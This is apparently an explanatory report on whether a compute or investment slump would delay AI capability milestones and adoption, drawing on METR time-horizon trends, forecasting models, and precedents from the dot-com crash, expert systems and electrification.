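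The rule fails when compute shrinks, because it would then predict shorter time horizons. Progress could stop in a slump, but it would not reverse, because developers would still have the models they had already trained and the methods they had discovered.

### How well the evidence supports the model

Whitfill and colleagues used two families of openly released models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to test whether γ is constant. The models in each family differ in training compute but share nearly the same algorithms, so C varies while A stays nearly fixed. If γ is constant, each family should form a straight line on a log-log graph of time horizon against training compute, and the two lines should have the same slope.

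They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' time horizons from their scores on other benchmarks. Across the 30 data points, a single slope explained about 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between models and benchmarks (R-squared 0.906). The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because all the Llama models were trained on the same text, which may have been too little for the biggest. Adjusting for this raised the R-squared to 0.949. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute made the time horizon 2.8 times as long.

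Whitfill and colleagues do not consider this decisive, because it covers only two families and the line still bends a little at the top. They also warn that a pattern from 2019 to 2025 may not continue. When they let γ fall as compute grows, the R-squared rose to 0.972, and their projected delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven. If extra compute is already bringing diminishing returns, their main results understate the effect of a slowdown.

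The test holds algorithms fixed, so it can't check the research equation, on which about half of the predicted slowdown depends. An estimate for OpenAI puts λ/β at 0.95, meaning efficiency grows almost as fast as experimental compute. If researchers instead kept finding improvements at the old pace regardless of how much compute they had, halving compute growth would slow the time horizon's growth by only about 26%, and a seven-month doubling time would lengthen to a little over nine months. *AI in 2030* also assumes that algorithmic progress relies on compute, but cites only "some evidence" for this and calls it a key uncertainty.

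### Why the longest tasks suffer the longest delays

Whitfill and colleagues based their projection on OpenAI's own forecasts of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute would keep growing after 2030 at the 2029–30 rate. On this path, OpenAI's compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the trend suggests.

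The length of these delays depends on how far away a milestone was when progress slowed. If the rate of progress halves at the start of 2028, a milestone that the old trend would have reached at the start of 2029 arrives one year late. A milestone due at the start of 2032 arrives four years late, in 2036, and one due in 2027 is not delayed. In general, if progress slows to 1/k of its former rate, a milestone that was x years away when the slowdown began arrives (k − 1) × x years late.

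Longer tasks have a larger x because AI reaches them later. Requiring higher reliability also makes x larger, since the tasks that a system completes 80% of the time are shorter than those it completes half the time. METR (2026) points out that some tasks are worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. AI would reach those tasks last on any trend, so a slump would delay them most.

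### Research without more compute

Researcher labour probably matters as well as compute. In one version of Whitfill and colleagues' research equation, labour counts for about two thirds of research input and compute for one third. OpenAI's staff has been growing 1.6-fold a year. If that continued while compute growth halved, growth in the time horizon would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. But in a real slump developers would probably also hire fewer people, and if staff growth halved too, the fall would be the full 50%.

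AI systems that do research could change this result more. Suppose the weights stay the same and compute initially quadruples every year, but AI assistance raises the growth of effective research labour from 1.6-fold to threefold a year just as compute growth halves. Growth in the time horizon would then fall by only about a quarter. In the extreme case, a "software-only singularity", AI improves its own software faster and faster without additional chips. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this by assumption and say their model holds only until such a process begins.

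METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence of how much AI already speeds up its own development. METR had access to internal data at Anthropic, which develops Claude. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI.

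The estimate is fragile. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

The 80% share is also disputed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a developer has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments. Counting that extra compute lowers AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. In the formula he uses, the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Halving research compute would therefore slow software progress by about 27% if labour stayed the same, and labour would have to become 76%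 more productive to make up for it. AI could supply some of that productivity, but AI systems that do research also need compute to run.

As in GATE, efficiency would keep improving for a while even if nobody added chips, but capabilities would grow far more slowly than on the current trend. In the research equation, the growth rate of A declines gradually when E is constant. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that efficiency now improves about 3.5-fold a year, though their confidence interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold. With β set at 1 for illustration, efficiency would rise about sevenfold over five years of frozen compute, and the time horizon would become 2.5 times as long. With β at 0.5, the time horizon would become 3.7 times as long. If the seven-month doubling trend continued instead, it would become about 380 times as long.

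Developers could also move compute from experiments to training. If training takes a tenth of research compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume in one version of their model, a developer could double its training compute by cutting experiments by a ninth. At a slope of 0.45, this would lengthen the time horizon by 37%, equal to about three months of progress on the seven-month trend, but the developer could not repeat it many times. A well-funded company could also rent more compute, perhaps cheaply if a slump left data centres short of customers. *AI in 2030* estimates that a leading training run uses only about 2.5% of the world's installed AI chips while it lasts.

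### When a slump would take effect

In a reply to a reader of his newsletter, the writer Benjamin Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in investment would slow AI much more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet. But he argued that share prices could crash without investment falling much, because the large technology companies that pay for most data centres earn steady revenues from other businesses. He found this less reassuring than he once had, because developers now borrow more of the money they invest.

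Todd also noted that past investment has determined much of the compute that will arrive over the next couple of years. If companies cut spending now, capabilities might not slow until the projects already funded were finished, and by then new advances might have brought investors back. This persuaded the reader, who came to doubt that lower investment and weaker capabilities would reinforce each other.

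An investment slump that began in 2028 might affect training runs mainly from 2030, because large data centres take years to build. Epoch AI estimates that developers can rent less than $30 million worth of chips almost at once, but that a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years to build. It puts the lead time at two to three years for a very large data centre with its own power plant, costing $10 to $30 billion, and at four to five years for a $300 billion project, which would need a new chip factory. These lead times would also slow the recovery, because developers that had stopped ordering capacity would have to wait for it again when investment returned.

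Lead times get longer as projects grow, so they slow compute growth even without a slump. A forecaster who has already allowed for this slowdown should not count it again as an effect of lower investment.

### What has changed since 2025

METR's time horizons have grown faster than the seven-month doubling that Whitfill and colleagues used, partly because measurement improved. In January 2026, METR introduced a new set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, while raising those for the newer GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11% (METR, 2026). Both changes made the trend steeper. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay about the new estimates, reports that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024.

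*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's trend in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, which is again tenfold a year. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

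If so, the 2033 projection for one-month tasks is probably out of date. Going from tasks that take a working week to tasks that take a working month requires about two doublings, or seven months at the current pace and 14 months at the old one. AI would reach one-month tasks by early 2028 at the latest, around the time that compute growth was expected to slow, so the slowdown would cause little or no delay. The delay calculation still applies to longer tasks and higher reliability.

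OpenAI's reported compute plans have also grown. Epoch AI cites an internal OpenAI forecast that the company's data-centre capacity will rise from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. It also cites testimony by OpenAI's president that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. If capacity reached 12 gigawatts in 2027, it would have grown 2.5-fold a year, slightly less than the threefold annual growth from 2023 to 2025. These plans suggest fast progress over the next year or two, but they don't show whether compute growth will slow after 2028, when the slowdown in the original projection begins.

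The speed-up in time horizons is hard to reconcile with the proportional rule. Going from threefold to tenfold a year roughly doubles the exponential growth rate, so under the rule compute growth should have doubled too, from about 4.5-fold to about 20-fold a year. No growth rate in Epoch AI's figures is close to that. Several explanations are possible, and they have different implications for a slump.

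One explanation is that in 2024 developers began using much more compute for reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. The method started from a small share of training compute. Both *METR Time Horizons* and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* argue that this growth cannot continue once the share is large, and that progress would then depend again on growth in total compute. The essay predicted that the slower pace would return in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November figures do not show it yet. If this explanation is right, part of the slowdown would come even with healthy investment, and a slump would make it worse.

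If AI assistance explains the speed-up instead, progress may now depend less on compute than it did in 2019–2025, in which case the proportional rule would overstate how much a slump would slow progress. The METR study at Anthropic partly supports this explanation, but Tadepalli's objection weakens the case for it.

The tests may also overstate real progress. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models still do worse on work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that on OpenAI's own research work, time horizons at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. This evidence covers only five months at one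 company, but real work is closer than the tests to what most firms would use AI for.

Errors in the analysis matter less for the trend. METR (2026) warns that its results have become more sensitive to analytical choices now that models complete most of its tasks, and a correction in March lowered recent time horizons by up to 20%. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 20% reduction is only about five weeks of progress.

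### How the AI Futures Project treats compute

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also extrapolates METR's trend, but its model includes human and AI labour as well as compute. The group expects growth in compute and staff to slow as developers run into limits on chips, energy, recruitment and investment. It also expects AI to speed up research, which would counteract the effect of that slowdown.

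With typical settings, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* predicts a "superhuman coder", an AI system far more productive than a leading developer's human programmers, in December 2031. The group's earlier model predicted one in January 2027. Slower projected growth in compute and staff accounts for about one year of this five-year delay. Another year comes from including the compute that software research needs for experiments, which the earlier model left out. Most of the remaining three years come from lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before a superhuman coder arrives.

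One year is much less than the four- and seven-year delays that Whitfill and colleagues found for one-month tasks, but the figures are not directly comparable because the milestones and assumed paths of compute differ. The AI Futures model also lets AI labour replace some of the lost growth. Under its typical settings, each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, so later doublings need less additional compute and a slowdown causes a shorter delay.

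New data changed the group's forecasts more than its compute adjustment had. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) reports shortening his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an AI system would need to fully automate coding, from three years to one. Mainly because of these changes, his median date for full coding automation moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. If automation arrived on that new date, a slump that began in 2029 would come too late to delay it.

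### A crash as evidence about the technology

The delays described so far happen because less money buys less compute, which slows progress. A crash can also be evidence that AI was already weaker than forecasters believed. Investors may sell because customers find AI less useful than hoped, or because each new model improves less than the last. If so, forecasters should lower their forecasts even if spending on compute does not fall.

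How much a crash should raise a forecaster's probability of a technical plateau depends on what caused the crash. For example, a forecaster might give a plateau a 30% probability and think the chance of a crash is 60% with a plateau and 20% without one. After a crash, the probability of a plateau would rise to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.14), or about 56%. If the crash came from a war or a rise in interest rates, which are equally likely with or without a plateau, the probability would stay at 30%.

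A forecaster who follows AI capabilities closely should learn less about them from a crash than one who does not. If recent models have done well in careful tests and in paid work, falling share prices add little evidence about the technology. Share prices are more informative when investors can see something that outsiders cannot, such as how many firms are about to cancel their contracts. Anyone who treats a crash as evidence of weaker technology also has to treat a boom as evidence of stronger technology.

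Adding the full causal delay to the full evidential one would overstate the total delay. On a plateau, extra compute adds little capability, so losing it causes little further delay. In the model, γ is then close to zero, and halving compute growth barely changes the path of the time horizon. The causal delay is longest when the technology is sound and investors abandon it for other reasons, but in that case the crash is the weakest evidence about what AI can do.

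## Would people and firms keep adopting AI through an investment slump?

An investment slump delays new AI systems but leaves existing ones in place, so people and firms could adopt more AI even in a year when investment falls. They could also adopt less if prices rose or suppliers closed. The best-documented precedent is the internet, which people kept using more after the crash of 2000, even though investors lost trillions of dollars. AI use is less certain to keep growing through a slump, mainly because AI equipment wears out sooner than internet equipment did and has less spare capacity.

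### Why adoption might continue

Once a developer has trained a model, it pays only to run it, so selling access makes sense at any price above the running cost, even if the developer never recovers the cost of training. The same is true of a data centre whose owner has already paid for the building and the chips. If the owner goes bankrupt, a buyer can take over for a fraction of the original cost and make a profit at prices that were too low for the first owner. Some models would remain available even without a buyer, because their developers have published the weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour), and anyone with suitable computers can run a copy.

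Firms also have plenty of room to expand their use of existing models. *The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which 78% of enterprises used AI in at least one business function in 2025, up from 55% in 2023. A firm that started with advertising could spend years extending the same models to purchasing, accounts and customer service.

Customers may keep buying AI even if investors lose heavily, because customers get most of the benefit of a new technology. Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovating companies in the United States kept only 3.7% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. If AI companies keep a similar share, their products can be well worth buying even if the companies are terrible investments.

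### Why adoption might falter

Today's AI prices may depend on investors' money. Goswami cites an analysis in which revenue and suppliers' financing together covered 17% of OpenAI's operating costs, while outside funding covered 75%. The Business Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue had risen from about $20 billion at the end of 2025 to over $40 billion, so those shares may have changed.

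A slump can push AI prices up by ending investors' subsidies and down by lowering the rent on computing. Suppose a supplier charges $100 for a service that costs $150 to provide, of which $90 pays for rented computing. If investors stop covering the loss, the supplier has to raise its price by 50% to break even. If the slump also halves the rent on computing, the service costs $105 to provide and the price has to rise by only 5%. Rents will fall that far only if data centres have spare capacity that no other customers want.

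Some suppliers would fail before they found a workable price, and customers who had built their operations around one supplier's model would have to rebuild them around another's. The second supplier might be in trouble too, because several AI companies finance one another. In September 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia committed to investing up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI committed to buying Nvidia's chips. Goswami warns that financial stress at one of these interconnected companies would spread to the others.

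Buyers may also lose confidence or run short of money. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* cites a finding by MIT researchers that 95% of companies had earned no return on their generative AI pilot projects. Managers can easily cut such projects. The article also cites a warning by Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, that a crash on the scale of 2000 could wipe out more than $20 trillion of American household wealth. Firms whose customers stopped spending would cut their own spending, including on software, though some might buy AI to save on wages.

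Robots and vehicles are harder to expand because wider use requires building more machines. If a company runs 10,000 driverless taxis that each last five years, it has to buy 2,000 a year to keep the fleet from shrinking. Two years without purchases would leave it with 6,000.

### The internet after 2000

The technology-heavy NASDAQ share index rose about fivefold between August 1995 and March 2000. It then lost nearly 77% of its value by September 2002, a fall that wiped out $4.4 trillion, according to *Bubbles and Crashes*, a history by Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch. American firms' investment in computers, communications equipment and software grew by 24% a year from 1995 to 2000, after inflation. It fell by nearly 11% in 2001, rose a little in 2002 and grew by 21% in 2003.

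Usage figures look very different. The table combines survey results from Pew Research Center's *Americans' Internet Access* (2015), official retail figures reproduced in ClickZ's *E-commerce Penetration on the Rise*, traffic estimates from Odlyzko's *Bytes and bits* (2002), and the price of a high-speed fibre link from Gerena's *Beyond the Turmoil*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond.

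| United States | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults online | – | 52% | 55% | 59% | 61% |
| Online retail sales, fourth quarter | $5.4bn | $9.2bn | $10.8bn | $13.8bn | – |
| Internet backbone traffic in December, thousand terabytes a month | 10–16 | 20–35 | 40–70 | – | – |
| Los Angeles–New York fibre link, yearly price | – | $1.8m | $590,000 | $194,000 | – |

Internet traffic doubled in 2001, as it had in each of the previous few years, and Odlyzko's *Internet Traffic Growth* (2003) found it still growing at close to that rate. Online retail sales also kept rising, but their growth fell from 71% in the year to late 2000 to 17% in the crash year that followed, then recovered to 28%.

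The number of internet users was more sensitive to the slump than traffic was. Pew Research Center (2003) reported that the number of American adults online rose from about 86 million in March 2000 to 126 million in August 2003, but hardly grew during 2002. Some people stopped going online. Pew found that the share of adults without a high-school degree who were online fell from 31% in January 2002 to 19% that December and recovered only to 26% by the following August, though part of that swing may be sampling error because the group is small. Meanwhile, the people who stayed online did more there. MediaPost's *Broadband Growth to Slow* reported that about 30 million Americans had broadband at home in March 2003, twice as many as at the end of 2001.

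The crash may not have caused the pause of 2002. More than half of American adults were online by then, and adoption normally slows after the halfway point. *The Internet hasn't reeled in everyone yet*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that many of those still offline objected to what they had heard about pornography and fraud. Cheaper credit would not have changed their minds. But the share of adults online jumped by five points in 2005, which suggests that something temporary had held it back.

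Revenue growth slowed far more than growth in use. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) estimates that internet companies' worldwide revenue doubled every year on average during the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, and that growth then slowed tenfold. He counts at most two more doublings between 2000 and 2025, after inflation. His upper limit for current revenue, $10 trillion a year, would allow nearly three, but the slowdown is very large either way. The crash can't explain all of it, because another ten years of doubling would have taken revenue to about $800 trillion a year, several times world output.

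Erdil expects growth in AI revenue to slow as well. Nvidia's growth had not slowed by mid-2026, when its quarterly revenue was 106% higher than a year earlier, as Fortune reported in August. If AI revenue growth does slow, the internet's history suggests that forecasters should lower their forecasts of users by a much smaller proportion, if at all.

#### Why internet use kept growing

*Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) traces the telecom crash to investors' realisation that the network's capacity, built and under construction, greatly exceeded its traffic. Customers still wanted the service, and the resulting price war helped them. The price of the link between Los Angeles and New York fell by 89% in two years. Bankrupt companies' assets sold for as little as one cent on the dollar, so the new owners could charge less.

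A slump that began because customers found AI disappointing would be different. Cheap capacity does little for someone who doesn't want the product.

Some people who wanted the cheap capacity also couldn't get it. Gerena explains that companies had overbuilt the long-distance lines between cities but not the "last mile" of cable to homes and small businesses. A telecom consultant he interviewed estimated that 96% of rural areas had no affordable high-speed access. Teligent, which was connecting buildings by antenna, went bankrupt before it could finish its network. For AI, the equivalent of the last mile is connecting a model to a firm's records, procedures and staff, which a glut of chips would not make much cheaper.

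The spread of home broadband shows that installation can continue in a slump if someone can still pay for it. Cable and telephone companies had millions of paying customers to support the investment. Similarly, a driverless-taxi company with a profitable parent, such as Alphabet's Waymo, could keep adding cars while a start-up had to stop.

### The expert-systems collapse

The expert-systems business of the 1980s fared worse than the internet business. An expert system applied hand-written rules, drawn from interviews with specialists, to tasks such as diagnosing faults or approving credit. Many ran on Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for the programming language that AI researchers preferred. The market for these machines, usually estimated at about half a billion dollars a year, collapsed in 1987 as cheaper general-purpose workstations became able to run the same programs. Over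 the next few years, most of the manufacturers and many sellers of expert-system software closed or moved into other work.

Some systems stayed in use after the industry that sold them collapsed. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, kept using XCON, which chose the components for each customer's order and, by the company's own estimate, saved tens of millions of dollars a year. But staff had to keep rewriting XCON's thousands of rules as products changed, and such upkeep led many firms to abandon their systems. Rule-based methods lasted longest in ordinary business software, such as programs that check loan applications, where sellers had stopped calling them AI.

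User counts as good as Pew's are hard to find for expert systems, so it is uncertain how far their use fell. Expert systems are also only loosely comparable to current AI. Each one did a single job and needed its own team of specialists to build it. A language model can do many jobs for hundreds of millions of people without a separate project for each job, so current AI is less likely to disappear from use than expert systems were.

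Current AI is, however, more vulnerable to suppliers closing than expert systems were. An expert system usually ran on the customer's own computers and kept working after its supplier closed. Many firms now use AI models over the internet, so they lose the service as soon as the supplier switches off its servers. Firms that run openly published models on their own equipment don't have this problem.

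### A study of 51 innovations

If most major technologies went through a bubble and still spread, a crash would be weak evidence against later adoption. *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues, 2018) tested for bubbles in the share prices of companies that commercialised 51 major innovations between 1825 and 2000, and found them for 37 of the 51 (73%). Bubbles were larger for innovations that were more radical, better known to the public, or able to help other products grow, as smartphones did for apps. The companies typically raised new capital during the bubble, and their shares outperformed from the start of the bubble to its end.

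None of those results measures how many people used the innovation afterwards. The closest one is about awareness, and people can know about a product for years without using it. INFORMS's *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018), the publisher's announcement, reports that the capital companies raised during a bubble was associated with faster and stronger growth in awareness of the innovation, even after the bubble burst.

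Sorescu and colleagues also studied only major innovations, which leaves out most of the products that lost their funding and vanished. Their study can therefore show that bubbles are common among technologies that mattered, but not how often a technology recovers from a crash. *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust* gives the count of 37 and adds that the internet blossomed only after its bust. But Pew found that half of American adults were online in 2000, so at least some of that growth came before the bust.

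### What an AI slump would leave behind

Goswami expects AI infrastructure to outlast the companies that paid for it, as railways and optical fibre did. But William Quinn, who co-wrote a history of bubbles, told Harford that financing Britain's railways through a bubble produced a badly designed network that still causes problems. Even so, trains could run on the tracks for generations.

Fibre had two advantages over AI chips, and the first was spare capacity. In *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, Odlyzko (2002) estimates that American long-distance capacity grew about 500-fold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. His estimates imply that traffic grew about 17-fold over the same period, so capacity outgrew traffic by a factor of roughly 30. Goswami estimates that 85 to 95% of fibre was unused at the peak. Traffic could therefore grow between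 seven- and twentyfold without another cable, and engineers kept finding ways to send more data through each one.

AI has much less spare capacity than the internet had. Goswami reports that many firms use well below half of the capacity of the AI chips they own, so their use could somewhat more than double on existing chips. But the newest chips are scarce, and under 1% of rentable data-centre space in Northern Virginia, the largest American market, was empty in 2024. Erdil found that AI revenue per chip had stayed roughly constant since ChatGPT appeared, which implies that sales grew about as fast as the supply of chips. If that still holds, a halt in construction would limit growth in AI use much sooner than it did for the internet. Goswami thinks companies are now building for workloads that do not yet exist, so there might be more spare capacity in a 2028 slump than in a 2026 one.

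Fibre's other advantage was its long life. Buyers could use bankrupt companies' cables for decades, while AI chips usually lose their economic value within a few years. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University, whom the Bulletin cites, attributes this to newer chips overtaking them and heavy use wearing them out. Newer chips should matter less in a slump if owners can't afford to upgrade, but the old chips would still wear out with use.

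The further purchases fall, the faster the stock of chips shrinks. The table shows an invented industry that had 100 units of chips and was buying 100 more each year when the slump began. In this example, chips wear out at 30% a year, the default rate in Epoch AI's GATE model.

| Purchases during the slump | Stock after two years | Stock after eight years |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at 100 a year | 205 | 312 |
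| Fall by half | 130 | 161 |
| Fall by 80% | 85 | 70 |
| Stop completely | 55 | 9 |

Purchases have to fall by more than 70% before the stock of computing capacity starts to shrink. The 2001 fall in American technology investment was much smaller, and an equal fall in AI spending would leave capacity growing. AI spending could fall further than technology investment did in 2001, because a handful of companies account for most of it and much of it pays for expansion. Goswami cites a projection that the largest five would spend 94% of their operating cash flow, after dividends and share buybacks, on capital investment in 2025 and 2026. That leaves them little room to expand without borrowing. The source of the money matters because, as Quinn observes, bubbles do limited damage when banks stay out of them.

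### Two years or most of a decade

A two-year slump would probably have little effect on how many people and firms use AI. After the 2000 crash, the number of American internet users stopped growing for about a year. A three-year halt, which lowered the ten-year adoption forecast from 64% to 53% in the earlier worked example, would therefore be a severe assumption for a two-year slump. Adoption can also change direction without a slump. The Bulletin reported that use among large American firms seemed to flatten or decline in 2025, when investment was booming. Later Census Bureau figures, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis cited in August 2026, show the share of all firms using AI rising from 18% to 22% in eight months.

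The share of work that AI does is more exposed to a slump, because some uses need far more computing than others. Erdil points out that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, generate large amounts of text for each action. A supplier short of chips or cash would have good reason to raise the price of agents first. Someone who asks a chatbot a few questions a day might notice no change, while a firm that had handed its invoicing to agents might give some of the work back to its staff.

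The dot-com record is a poor guide to a slump lasting most of a decade, because technology investment was growing strongly again by 2003. Long-distance fibre is a closer comparison. By Goswami's account, the excess capacity took about ten years to absorb, and its low price supported new online businesses in the meantime. AI chips would not last that long. If purchases stayed 80% lower for eight years, the industry in the table would have 30% fewer chips than at the start. Better software would let the remaining chips do more, so the number of users could still rise. But lower investment would also mean that models improved far less than expected, so fewer tasks would be worth handing over to them. That would lower the adoption ceiling itself, and catching up later on the same curve would not raise it.

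Driverless vehicles would fare worst among the measures of use. The company with 10,000 taxis would have none left after five years without purchases, however good its software was. But if each car earned more than it cost, a sensible owner would buy replacements before then, so a long slump is more likely to stop a profitable fleet from growing than to eliminate it. An unprofitable fleet would disappear when its backers stopped funding it.

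People could go on using AI as before even if construction of new data centres almost stopped. The buildings and their power supply would outlast the chips inside them. Ari Peskoe, an energy lawyer at Harvard, told the Bulletin that long-distance power lines would be useful in many futures, even if much of the local equipment became unnecessary. After a slump, developers could put new chips into existing buildings faster than they could build new data centres. A slump from 2028 to 2030 would leave them six years to do so before 2036, and one that lasted until 2035 would leave them one year.

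## Would a sudden breakthrough speed up deployment within ten years?

A breakthrough would make more capable AI available sooner, but people and firms would still have to find uses for it, change how they work and, in some fields, wait for regulatory approval. If those steps take decades, even a very large jump in capability would hardly change a ten-year deployment forecast. This argument is strong for robots and heavily regulated work but weaker for software that runs on computers people already own, especially if the forecast measures how much work AI does rather than how many firms use it.

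### The argument that deployment would stay slow

The argument has three premises. People take up new technologies years or decades after the technologies first work. The delay comes from regulation, legal liability, supply chains, habit and the need to reorganise work. A better AI model would remove few of these obstacles within ten years.

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks (2026) describes four processes that forecasters often confuse. A research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Hype can build much faster, and usually dies down when new hype replaces it. Software typically takes 20 years or more to go from a well-engineered product to mass adoption, and hardware takes longer. Reshaping the economy takes over 50 years of continuous use at scale. On this account, a breakthrough would shorten the research and set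 off hype, but mass adoption would have barely begun ten years later.

Brooks's software example is the operating system Unix, which Bell Labs began developing in 1969. Companies were selling versions of it 15 years later, but Microsoft Windows became dominant. Programmers began a free version, Linux, in 1991. Every computer science graduate student had heard of it within five years, yet Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. Linux now runs on billions of mobile devices and most of the servers behind online services. Microsoft's adoption date overstates how long Linux took to spread, because Linux competed with Microsoft's own product and many other firms had adopted it years earlier.

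Brooks's hardware example is the driverless car. He first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich in 1987, and first rode in a forerunner of Waymo's taxis in 2012. Waymo now has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny number compared with the city's cars. But for much of that time, engineers were still working to make the cars drive reliably. Brooks defines mass adoption as starting with a well-engineered product, so part of that time counts as research, which a breakthrough could have shortened.

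Brooks's *Deployment at scale takes decades* also describes robots that build a map of their surroundings as they move. He and a French team independently published the central idea in 1985, and it took about thirty years to become practical. According to Brooks, it became practical at large scale because of cheap graphics chips, which manufacturers now produce in quantity for AI. A breakthrough in AI could similarly remove an obstacle to deploying products that need better software.

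The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more detailed case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean like electricity or the internet, which changed society profoundly but gradually. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay on the blog Second Thoughts, summarises the four stages they describe: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms start using them, and organisations, laws and norms change to support that use. Each stage has a limit on how fast it can go, and the earlier stages depend on lessons from the later ones.

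Safety concerns slow the later stages most. A hospital cannot infer from a good laboratory result that a system will work on its own patients. The medical software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Hospitals would at first have the same doubt about a breakthrough model, even if it had high test scores.

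In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add that AI often speeds up parts of a job that aren't the bottleneck. Earlier software has already sped up much of the work that computers do well, and regulation or other outside constraints slow the rest. American air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite its obvious drawbacks, even though better equipment is available. They conclude that a breakthrough announced tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of their view. They also write in *At a glance*, an index of their essays, that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts.

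### Factory electrification

The economist Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) gives the standard historical example. A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine turning a long overhead shaft, which drove each machine by belt. Many owners who bought an electric motor used it to turn the old shaft. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work and put up cheaper single-storey buildings.

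Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900 and took roughly two more decades to reach half. If their share followed a logistic curve to 100%, it would have been only about 19% in 1910. According to David and more recent research cited by Sarma and colleagues, productivity gains across manufacturing came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity.

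Steam had taken even longer to affect productivity. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, whose work the IMF (2025) summarises, found that it did so in Britain only after 1830, more than half a century after James Watt patented his engine. Industries that used steam were at first too small a part of the economy to raise its overall growth.

Both histories are mainly about productivity, so they are better evidence about AI's effect on economic growth than about how widely it is used. Around 1920, half of factory power was already electric, but much of the productivity gain was still to come. Applying the full delay of two to four decades to the number of firms using AI would therefore confuse adoption with productivity gains.

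The choice of precedent also matters. The economist Paul Krugman considers electrification a good example but gives equal weight to two others. The productivity boom after the Second World War did not depend on radical new technologies, and the boom that computers brought in the 1990s and 2000s ended disappointingly early. Neither fits a rule that a major invention leads to a major gain after a fixed delay.

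### How AI might spread faster

#### Existing networks

AI can reach people through devices they already have, while electricity needed wires, motors and new buildings. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, note that electricity reached farm households over 30 years after it reached cities, and that personal computers took 20 years to reach most American homes. The internet took about five years to reach a level of adoption that generative AI reached in two. Their employer, Anthropic, sells AI, but the comparison comes from independent economists.

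Developers can also release a better model inside a product that people already use. In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, Yafah Edelman, the organisation's head of data, predicted that new capabilities would spread within a year or two, and possibly within months. OpenAI can add a feature to ChatGPT, advertise it to every user and point it out to people whose past requests suggest they need it.

Usage of Anthropic's Claude gives some support for this. Between early 2025 and August 2025, Anthropic added web search and a research mode, and the share of conversations about internet and library research rose from 0.003% to 0.27%. That is a ninetyfold increase within months of a product change, but more than 99% of conversations were still about other subjects.

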